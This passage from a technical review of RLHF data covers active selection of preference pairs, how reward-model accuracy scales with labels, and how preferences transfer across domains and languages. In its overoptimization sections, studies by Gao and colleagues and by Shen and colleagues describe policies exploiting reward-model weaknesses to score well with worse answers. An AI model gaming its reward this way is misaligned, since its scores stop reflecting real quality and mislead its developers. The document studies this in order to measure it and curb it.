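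This argument depends on raters trying equally hard on every pair. If they guess when two answers look alike, or fall back on a habit such as choosing the longer one, the labels may be worse than the formula predicts. *Beyond Labels* (2026) deals with the same trade-off in classification. It expects annotators to be uncertain about items near the boundary between two classes, and its method weighs the information in a question against the effort of answering it. Raters also differ in reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* describes methods that choose the rater as well as the comparison, which would let a developer send close pairs to the most reliable raters.

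Resolving a near-tie may also do little to improve the policy, because it hardly matters which of two almost equal answers the policy prefers. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that pairs with a clear difference in quality were much better for training with DPO. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they collected answers from 30 open models and tried several ways of choosing two answers to compare. A language model judged the answers.

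| How the method chose the pair | Average gain on four tests after DPO | Reward-model gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely to be the best and one likely to be the worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
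| A large Qwen model's answer over a small one's, with no judge (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs did worse than random choice for DPO and made no significant difference for reward models. Choosing pairs of strong answers, which are often nearly tied, did worse than random choice for both. DPO trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large predicted gap between the answers beat DPO trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match the full dataset.

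The last method in the table used no labels, because it assumed that the large model's answer was better, and it gave the best results with DPO. This counts against the claim that predictable comparisons teach little. DPO also learns from the content of the two answers, moving toward one and away from the other, so a pair can be useful even when the winner is predictable. For training a reward model, this method's pairs were much worse than random ones, probably because they always came from the same two models.

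Most of the gain after DPO came from one of the four tests, AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers. DeltaUCB raised that score by 28.1 points, compared with 7.7 for random pairs. On school mathematics, DeltaUCB raised the score by only 4.0 points and random pairs by 2.4.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no similar benefit for models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with online DPO. The active method chose the prompts for which the policy's output was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference. The researchers tested it on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, with several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. It had no consistent advantage in win rate over random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long.

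Active selection did help in one unstable case. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with a safety reward model as judge, random selection lowered its average score on general ability tests by 9.6 points, mainly because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score barely changed. The differences between the two methods were much smaller for the stronger models.

The source of the answers may explain why large gaps helped in one experiment and not in the other. Melikidze and colleagues could pair answers from very different models, whereas Oh and colleagues had only answers from the current policy, which probably differed less in quality. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection method, which did not use ensemble variance. Asghari and colleagues found that updating the policy online without a reward model was not competitive. The negative result from Oh and colleagues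 is therefore a reason to doubt that active selection helps in general, but it does not contradict the tenfold gain that Asghari and colleagues reported.

### Tests with human labels

Several researchers have tested active selection on human labels, mostly by hiding the labels in an existing dataset and letting the method choose which to reveal. These labels include the inconsistency of real human judgments. But the method can choose only among pairs that someone has already labelled, so the tests may understate how well it would work if it could choose new pairs.

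In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested three rules for choosing comparisons from OpenAI's Reddit summary data. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one the rule ranked highest, up to a total of 4,096. One rule chose the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, another chose the pair with the highest ensemble variance, and the third used a randomly chosen ensemble member. None was significantly better than choosing at random.

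They suggest that the 50% rule failed because it favored pairs on which people's choices are highly random. The variance rule should avoid such pairs, but the ensemble's uncertainty was a poor predictor of its errors. In a separate test with simulated labels, the correlation between the two was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same language model. The members of Google DeepMind's ensemble also share one language model, but it includes fixed random networks to keep the members different. Nobody has shown that this is enough to make the variance rule work with human labels.

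Melo and colleagues identified another problem. A method that chooses many pairs at once by uncertainty alone may choose near-duplicates, because the same gap in its knowledge makes all of them look informative. They added a term that rewards variety:

value of a pair = uncertainty about its winner + β × variety of the chosen prompts

β sets how much variety counts. With this rule, they needed 33% fewer human labels than random choice on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which is a saving of about 1.5 times and 3 times. They measured how well the model predicted people's choices and did not train a policy with it.

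Zhao and Jun tested their near-tie rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They chose 50 comparisons at a time and trained only a final scoring layer on top of a fixed language model with 2 billion parameters. Reward models trained on comparisons chosen by their rule predicted human choices more accurately than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other active methods. When they used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to new prompts, two larger reward models generally gave higher scores to the answers picked using their rule, although some differences were within the margin of error. They leave open how much the rule would improve a trained policy.

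*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reports worse results on simulated control tasks. When a simulated rater always preferred the attempt with the higher true reward, choosing comparisons by how much their labels were estimated to reveal about the reward model beat choosing at random. Choosing by variance did not help the two best methods. With labels from a crowd of real people, none of the active methods beat random choice. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd had several different sets of preferences, which their methods treated as one.

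The gains on human labels range from nothing to about threefold, well below the tenfold gain in simulation. Christiano and colleagues used active selection while people were labelling, and Gleave and Irving report that it made learning more efficient in about three-quarters of the robot and Atari tasks tested. None of these studies had people label new language-model outputs as the method chose them.

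### Narrow and broad sets of prompts

Asghari and colleagues note that the earlier gains of two to five times came from a much narrower range of prompts than theirs. If active selection saved more labels on broader tasks, that would be important, because those tasks may need the most labels. But their experiment also differed from earlier ones in its models, its training method and its simulated rater, so the larger gain may have nothing to do with breadth.

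Choosing comparisons well may save more labels when the task is broad. A broad set of prompts contains many common requests that the reward model soon learns to handle and some rare ones that it does not. Random sampling uses most of the labels on the common requests, while a method that chooses prompts could focus on the rare ones.

Google DeepMind's method could not save labels this way because it chose which outputs to compare but not which prompts to use. Every training prompt received one label, even if the reward model already handled that kind of request well. Asghari and colleagues list choosing prompts as future work. Melo and colleagues' results suggest that it could help, although each of their datasets covered only one kind of task. Oh and colleagues also chose prompts, from broader collections, and saw little benefit.

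Melikidze and colleagues repeated their experiment on three other collections, with 80,000 to 272,000 prompts. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap also beat the other practical methods on all three. But these results cannot show how breadth affects the saving, because the collections differ in purpose, quality and size, and none is as narrow as a single task.

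## How much each added comparison improves the model

In most published measurements, extra comparisons kept helping, but each one added less than those before it. How much a developer loses by collecting fewer depends on how quickly these gains shrink. If the first 10,000 comparisons teach a reward model nearly everything it can learn, Meta wasted most of the 1.4 million it collected for Llama 2. If the reward model keeps improving at nearly the same rate, stopping at 10,000 gives up most of the benefit.

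### Accuracy gained per doubling

Reward-model accuracy is the simplest measure of improvement. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that doubling the number of comparisons raised this accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If every doubling adds the same amount, each point takes more new comparisons than the last. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 16,000 would take 8,000 new ones, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 would take 32,000 for the same gain.

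Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to Anthropic's helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the predicted accuracy is 72%.

The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. Machine-learning papers usually use the natural logarithm. With that base, doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.693 = 0.0104, or 1.04 percentage points, which is close to OpenAI's figure. With base 10, it adds only 0.45 points. Either way, doubling the size of the reward model adds less than half as much as doubling the data.

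Under Anthropic's formula, using the natural logarithm, adding 1,000 comparisons to a dataset of 10,000 raises accuracy by about 0.14 percentage points, but adding them to a dataset of a million raises it by only 0.0015 points. Raising accuracy from 72% to 80% would take more than 16 million comparisons, if raters are consistent enough for 80% to be possible. The estimates for a million comparisons or more extrapolate far beyond the evidence, because Anthropic had only about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons when it fitted the formula.

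The formula also failed on other data. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on OpenAI's summarization comparisons, the results changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion. They suggest this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. OpenAI's figure of 1.1 points comes from the same comparisons, so it may also vary widely with model size. Results on Anthropic's own data were also less regular when the researchers trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together than when they trained on either alone.

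Meta's measurements for Llama 2 cover the most data. The reward model's accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million comparisons, including those from public datasets. But Meta collected its own comparisons in weekly batches, using successive versions of the chatbot, so some of the later gains may come from newer outputs rather than more labels.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a reward model judges the outputs that matter most late in training. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both outputs in a pair had high scores. Such pairs are rarer in the training data, and their outputs differ more subtly and have closer scores. Because RLHF moves the policy toward high-scoring outputs, the reward model ends up judging the kind of pair on which it is least accurate.

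### Overoptimization and the size of the dataset

A policy trained against a reward model learns to produce outputs with high scores, whether or not those outputs are good. Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. If both follow normal distributions, on average only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, because outputs with unusually high scores tend to have both high quality and an error that raises the score.

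Errors of this kind slow improvement but don't reverse it. Quality falls when the policy starts producing outputs unlike those the raters compared. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra words have stopped helping.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, measured the effect of added comparisons in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimized outputs for the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model.

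They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling moves the policy by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 outputs and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score changed as follows:

gain from best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

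gain from reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1 when d is 2 and falls back to zero when d is 4. If more comparisons reduce β to 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. The better reward model gives a larger improvement and lets the policy move further before quality starts to fall.

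Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. A simple formula could describe how α and β changed with the size of the reward model, but not how they changed with the amount of data.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models needed just as many comparisons to start improving. The researchers caution that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other results, so it may be a quirk of their experiment.

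One experiment tested whether small datasets did badly simply because they gave the model too few training steps. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while training on four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially.

There is weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on new comparisons resist overoptimization about equally well, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. If so, a developer could make up for missing comparisons, at least partly, by using a larger reward model.

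These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which is long obsolete. The gold model also always picked the output it scored higher, whereas people disagree and make mistakes. The threshold of 2,000 is therefore unlikely to hold everywhere. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe used newer models and needed only 500 human labels.

Bai and colleagues saw a similar effect with human labels. They split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its outputs with the other. The scores from the two models rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher than the second's. This test cannot detect errors that both reward models share. If the raters in both halves rewarded confident mistakes, for example, both scores would keep rising.

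A KL penalty limits the damage from over-optimizing the reward model but may not improve the best result. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not change the model's quality at any given distance from the starting policy, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

### More prompts without more labels

Two studies of newer models found that adding data brought only small gains, but this finding mainly concerns the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which need no human labels.

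Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, collected more than 200,000 such prompts to train GLM4-9B, a Chinese open model with 9 billion parameters. The reward rose throughout training, but scores on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly at first and then barely changed. Having the policy write more answers to each prompt also helped, though most of the gain came from going from one answer to four.

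Overall gains were modest. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 50.7 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. It reached 52.3 with four answers per prompt and 53.0 with 16. A larger reward model, with 32 billion parameters, raised the score to 53.5 with four answers. Larger policies gained less from that reward model, with the average improvement on reasoning tests falling from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

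More data for the reward model brought clearer gains. Hou and colleagues tested this with 11,000 mathematics questions and up to 40 solutions to each. They had the trained reward models pick the best of several new solutions and counted how often the choice was correct. Adding questions and adding solutions per question both helped, but for the same total number of solutions, it was better to have more questions. Training on 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each produced a better reward model than training on 1,375 questions with 40 each, although both sets contain 55,000 solutions.

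Hou and colleagues advise collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model but only a moderate number of good prompts for the policy. The test used solutions marked correct or incorrect rather than comparisons, so it doesn't measure how much human preference data helps. On a general test of Chinese-language assistants, the smaller reward model outperformed the larger one. Hou and colleagues suspect the larger model had fitted the noise in people's preferences.

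In a much larger experiment at ByteDance, described in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million prompts to the million they already had, and the policy did not improve. The reward model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer, with 0.5 meaning the two were equally good. The policy's answers scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the references and had scored well because the policy had exploited weaknesses in the reward model.

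They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for task type, and added them to the original million. This worked better than the original prompts alone. Adding 20% or 50% gave worse results than adding 10%.

The main results combine prompt selection with a second change, training on coding and mathematics first. With both changes, the larger of two models improved from 34.0 to 35.4 on the harder of two automatic tests, and from 64.4 to 67.6 in a human evaluation. Prompt selection alone raised the automatic test score to 35.1, which is most of the gain on that test.

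The quality of the reward also determined how long training kept improving results. On tasks where a program could check the answers, results improved throughout the run. With a reward model that compared answers to known correct ones, they improved until about step 2,800. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, they began to fall after about step 2,100. Shen and colleagues did not test whether more human comparisons would have delayed the decline, but the results fit the pattern Gao and colleagues measured. Once the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, more prompts give it more chances to do so.

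### A formula for the amount of data

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula for the effect of data size by treating RLHF as choosing from a pool of possible outputs. Gao and colleagues had no such formula.

The true qualities of the outputs in the pool follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each output is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p, which measures how much prompts overlap. If p is 1, every comparison is relevant to every prompt. If p is 0.01, only one in 100 of the outputs that raters compared is relevant to a new prompt.

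The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K. For a new prompt, the policy chooses a suitable output, and its gain is how much better than average that output is. The limit on the gain follows in four steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. They reveal nothing about any other output, so choosing one of the others brings no gain on average.
2. Of the outputs that raters compared, an average of at most 2pM suit the new prompt.
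3. Even with perfect knowledge of these outputs, the policy can do no better than choose the best one.
4. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is on average no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

The last step has a short proof. For any positive number t, consider e^(t × gain) for each suitable output. The value for the best output cannot exceed the sum of the values for all of them. For a normal distribution, each value averages e^(t²σ²/2), and there are at most 2pM of them on average. Adding one more option, an output of average quality to fall back on, makes the number 1 + 2pM. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

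average gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t is √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, and it then equals σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The KL budget sets a separate limit. Choosing the best of n outputs uses a KL divergence of at most log n, so a budget of K allows the policy to choose from roughly e^K outputs. By the same reasoning, this limits the gain to about σ√(2K), and Aouad and colleagues prove that this limit holds for every policy within the budget. The lower of the two limits applies:

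gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

If the KL budget is large enough not to matter, the formula gives these limits:

| Comparisons | Limit if p = 1 | Limit if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90σ | 2.47σ |
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 3.26σ |
| 100,000 | 4.94σ | 3.90σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ | 4.45σ |

A large dataset helps more when prompts overlap less. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 21% at p = 1, but by 37% at p = 0.01.

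Low overlap also increases the amount of data needed. The formula depends only on p multiplied by M, so with p = 0.01 a developer needs a million comparisons to reach the limit that 10,000 would give with p = 1. If a broader task reduces overlap in this way, the number of comparisons needed grows as fast as it would if the different kinds of request shared no preferences.

The formula also suggests a KL budget of log(1 + 2pM), which for 10,000 comparisons is 9.9 at p = 1 and 5.3 at p = 0.01. A smaller budget leaves some of the possible improvement unused, while a larger one risks overoptimization without raising the limit. A developer who collects more data can let the policy move only a little further, because the logarithm grows slowly.

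### How far to trust the formula

The figures in the table are upper limits, not predictions. Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can achieve gains that grow in a similar way, using a dataset that compares every pair in a small group of outputs. With 10,000 comparisons, the group can have 141 outputs. If the labels contain no errors and p is 1, the policy can find the best of the 141, which is on average about 2.6σ better than the mean, compared with the limit of 4.45σ. They prove that gains also grow this way when labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, although the gains can be smaller.

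The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model instead of people. This model labelled 300 pairs of outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, or 300,000 comparisons in total. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used these trained reward models to choose outputs for 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gain at any level of optimization.

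For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this gain and a straight line in log M explained 99.0%, which is not a significant difference. With noisy labels, log M fitted this model slightly better. For the two larger reward models, the square root of log M fitted significantly better when labels had no errors. Curves in which the gain grew with M itself, or with the square root of M, fitted much worse in every case.

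The choice between the two good fits makes little difference to a developer, because both predict diminishing returns. Increasing the dataset from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add about 59% of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 under the square root of log M, and about 74% under log M.

The experiment also increased the variety of prompts along with the number of comparisons, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. The smallest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of two prompts, and the researchers enlarged it by adding prompts. Ordinary preference datasets usually have only a few comparisons per prompt, and 600 comparisons could cover as many as 600 prompts. The researchers also selected or reweighted outputs from the starting policy instead of training new policies.

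Nobody has measured p, and it would be hard to say what value applies to a real chatbot. Aouad and colleagues call it "stylized", say it isn't central to their analysis, and don't estimate it from their data. The formula also treats all prompts as equally related, though two programming questions probably have more in common than a programming question and a request for a poem.

A more basic simplification is the assumption that comparisons provide no information about outputs raters have not seen. Real reward models generalize to such outputs. For example, if raters consistently prefer answers that admit uncertainty, a reward model can apply that preference to millions of new outputs. The numbers in the table are therefore less useful than the general pattern of steadily falling returns, which also appears in OpenAI's and Anthropic's accuracy measurements.

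### Why better-chosen comparisons can still save so many

The formula assumes that the developer chooses every pair before learning anything about output quality. Active selection and online collection use earlier labels to decide what to label next, so the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues reported does not contradict the formula. Aouad and colleagues leave methods that choose pairs this way to future work.

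Choosing pairs as the results come in can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose again that labels contain no errors and every output suits every prompt. In a knockout tournament, the developer compares two outputs, then compares the winner with a new output, and so on. After 10,000 comparisons, the remaining output is the best of 10,001, about 3.9σ above average. Comparing every pair finds only the best of 141 outputs with the same number of comparisons, and would need about 50 million to find the best of 10,001. The tournament's result is closer to the limit of 4.45σ but still below it. With real raters, one mistaken label could eliminate the best output, so the reduction would be smaller.

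Online collection also changes which outputs are available. The formula measures improvement over one fixed starting policy, but a developer who retrains the policy can then collect comparisons of its better outputs. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing the reward model k times at equal intervals during training. If α and β stay the same in every round, and the distances the policy moves in each round add up, the final gain increases by:

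extra gain = β × d × log k

The benefit is largest where overoptimization is strongest, because β is high there. The researchers did not test this estimate with repeated rounds, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

A small improvement in quality can also appear as a large saving in labels, and the saving grows as the curve flattens. At p = 1, the formula's limit is 4.60σ with 20,000 comparisons and 5.08σ with 200,000, so a method that improves the gain from 20,000 comparisons by about 10% would match ten times as much data.

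## Whether preferences learned in one domain carry over to another

Adding a domain to a reward model's training costs little if comparisons from earlier domains have already improved its judgement there. Aouad and colleagues represented this overlap with the number p, which nobody has measured. A simpler sum shows how much depends on it:

N = n × (1 + (K − 1) × (1 − t))

Suppose each of ten domains would need 5,000 comparisons on its own. With no transfer between domains, the total is 50,000. If transfer meets half the need in each of the nine domains after the first, the total is 5,000 + 9 × 2,500 = 27,500. With full transfer, the total is 5,000.

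Preference labels from one domain can also make another harder to learn. For example, Anthropic's reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did worse than chance at judging harmlessness.

Researchers rarely measure t. They usually train a reward model in one domain and report its accuracy in another, which gives only a rough idea of the labels saved. If accuracy in a new domain rose by 1.1 percentage points per doubling of labels, as it did for OpenAI's summaries, data from other domains that added 1.1 points would replace half of the new domain's own labels. Even a small gain in accuracy from transfer could save a lot of labelling.

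### More tasks or more examples of each

An early test of variety against volume used demonstrations instead of comparisons. For *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), researchers collected more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions. They fine-tuned T5, a family of Google language models that is now obsolete, on up to 757 of these tasks and tested it on 119 others. They varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately:

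- More tasks kept helping. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score by roughly the same amount, all the way to 757.
- More examples of each task stopped helping at 64.

A wider variety of training tasks could make up for a smaller model. A T5 model trained on all 757 tasks scored almost the same (48.0) as a larger one trained on 128 tasks (48.4). The scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

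Training on other tasks helped less than training on the test tasks. Fine-tuning on other tasks raised the score of the largest English model, with 11 billion parameters, from 30.2 to 62.0 on tasks it had not seen. A model of the same size trained on 1,000 examples of each test task scored 74.3. Training on other tasks therefore produced about 72% of the improvement that training on the test tasks did.

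Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern in their mathematics reward models, which improved more with new questions than with more solutions to the same ones. But neither experiment used human comparisons.

### Gains that stay within one dataset

Shen and colleagues tested preference data directly in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They compared four public datasets with between 30,000 and 200,000 examples:

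- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies
- UltraFeedback, a general dataset with labels from GPT-4
- LMSYS, the choices of people using a public chatbot site
- SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety

Reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters became more accurate on new examples from a dataset as they were trained on more of it. The gains were largest on SafeRLHF, averaging between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling of the training data, depending on the model.

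On RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety, more data usually did not raise the score and sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat at every size, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

The reason may be that a dataset's first 10,000 or so examples teach most of what applies elsewhere, while later ones mainly teach patterns specific to its own raters and prompts. If so, a developer who wants a broader reward model should switch to a different kind of data at that point. Mistaken labels are probably not the main reason. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels, the reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on the dataset's own test, and their RewardBench scores held up similarly well.

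These reward models started from language models released in 2023 or earlier. The datasets differ in many ways besides subject, so the results can't show which differences limited transfer.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team tested transfer with far more data in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. Each pair answers the same question, and the preferred answer is the one with the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes). The votes are human judgements, but they were free, and voters did not have to compare the two answers directly.

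The researchers trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. They then measured the loss on comparisons from other sources as training progressed. The effect of more data depended on what the test measured:

- On adversarial tests, in which the worse answer is well written but contains a planted error, misses the point or is incomplete, models of all three sizes improved steadily. Each doubling of the data reduced the loss by about the same percentage.
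- On objective tests, such as mathematics, programming and science questions with known answers, the benefit depended on model size. The smallest model improved on none of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones. The largest improved on all six.
- On subjective tests, which ask which reply people or GPT-4 preferred, none of the models kept improving with more data. Their losses soon levelled off or even rose.

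The adversarial result matters for overoptimization. Wang and colleagues suggest that policies can exploit reward models partly because those models were trained on too little data.

The researchers think differences in style may explain the subjective result. Early in training, a model correctly judged 82% of the forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. With more data, it improved on the second group without losing accuracy on the first, so it relied less on length. Many chatbot users and AI judges prefer long answers, so a reward model that relies less on length can look worse on their comparisons.

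Correcting the scores for length and formatting put the largest model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three subjective tests, but more training data still brought no improvement. The correction barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed strict guidelines, so style cannot explain the lack of progress there. Another possible explanation is that Stack Exchange voters and chatbot users want different things from an answer.

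### Subject matter and the standard of judgement

An experiment with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums supports that explanation. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 84.4% on RewardBench when trained on Stack Exchange, 77.0% when trained on Reddit, and 69.0% when trained on Quora, a general question-and-answer site.

The subject of the questions mattered much less. Training only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site and training only on its main programming site both gave 83.3%. Using more questions on rare programming topics made little difference. Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that human preferences do not depend on the domain.

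Changing the subject within one community made little difference, but moving to a different community made a large one. Voters on Stack Exchange's mathematics and programming sites probably apply much the same standard, which is whether an answer is correct and complete. The results suggest only that preferences transfer well between subjects when raters share a standard.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference provides a similar comparison with labels collected for training. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on parts of the dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, a test in English:

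| Training data | Comparisons, including ties | RM-Bench overall | RM-Bench code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5% | 66.1% |
| Everything except code | 31,619 | 76.6% | 68.4% |
| General requests only | 18,638 | 77.1% | 63.1% |
| Science and mathematics only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.5% |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Other languages only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 66.8% |

The model trained only on science and mathematics comparisons did as well overall as the one trained on the full dataset, which is more than eight times as large. It also did better on code than the model trained only on code comparisons. NVIDIA had asked its code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas the test counts only correctness. The code-only model was right 94.0% of the time when the better answer also had the more attractive style, but only 52.2% of the time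 when the worse answer did.

All these models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so some of the apparent transfer may come from Meta's post-training. Most of the differences in overall score are also small and may partly reflect chance.

The reward model with the highest overall benchmark score did not produce the best policy. It was trained on languages other than English, and it scored highest mainly because it was less likely to wrongly favor longer answers. When NVIDIA used it to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the policy's score on Arena Hard, an AI-judged test of difficult requests, rose from 62.4 to 69.8. The reward model trained on the three English subsets raised the score to 87.0. Each policy was trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, which may account for much of the gap.

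### Using forum votes to save on labels

A reward model trained on forum votes may not know what chatbot users prefer, but it can still be a better starting point for learning it. The WorldPM researchers fine-tuned reward models on three preference datasets, with and without the forum training first. These are the results for the 72-billion-parameter model, corrected for length and formatting:

| Test | 7,000 samples (HelpSteer2) | 100,000 samples (UltraFeedback) | 800,000 samples (RLHFlow) |
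|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of chatbot users | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Mathematics | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Programming | 70.5% → 78.8% | 75.0% → 79.5% | 82.3% → 82.4% |
| Deceptive answers | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

Each cell shows accuracy without forum training, then with it. Forum training helped most with the smallest dataset, and its benefit had nearly disappeared on two of the four tests by 800,000 samples. Results on safety were mixed at every size.

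With forum training, 7,000 samples beat 100,000 samples without it on all four tests. The implied reduction in samples, at least 14-fold, is not a fair measure of t because the two datasets' labels differ in quality. When neither dataset was combined with forum training, the larger one was only 0.3 to 4.5 points ahead. The reduction also excludes the votes behind the 15 million forum pairs, although the developer did not have to pay for those votes.

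Forum training also improved policies. The researchers trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one with forum training and one without, and used each for reinforcement learning. Forum training raised the policy's score on Alibaba's internal tests from 56.6 to 64.5 for code and from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing, but only from 70.3 to 71.4 for open questions. The gains were smaller on three public tests. The improvement in writing suggests that forum votes can help with a subjective task once a model has also trained on more relevant comparisons.

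### From English to other languages

Researchers can study transfer between languages by translating a set of comparisons and leaving everything else unchanged. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) gathered 86,000 English comparisons and had a model translate them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on each version and tested them on translations of RewardBench.

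In all four languages, the models trained in English were on average 2.6 to 6.0 points more accurate than models trained in the language of the test. The clear exception was everyday chat in Chinese, where training in English lowered accuracy by 11 points for one model and 14 for the other.

Hong and colleagues suggest that training in English does less damage to what a model learned about other languages in pretraining. Translation errors may also have weakened the models trained in other languages. The largest advantage for English, 27 points, was on reasoning in Chinese. That category includes a lot of code, which translation can easily spoil. The experiment therefore shows that English comparisons can be more useful than their machine translations, but not that they are more useful than comparisons made by Chinese speakers.

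A reward model that transfers well can still be more accurate in some languages than in others. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. According to *mR3* (2025), reward models trained only on English scored highest on the English version of RewardBench but fell behind on multilingual tests. Training in many languages narrowed the gap.

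In *CroCo* (2026), a newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model beat the earlier baseline models on comparisons translated into 23 languages. A mostly English dataset like Skywork's can therefore produce a good multilingual reward model if the underlying language model knows the other languages well.

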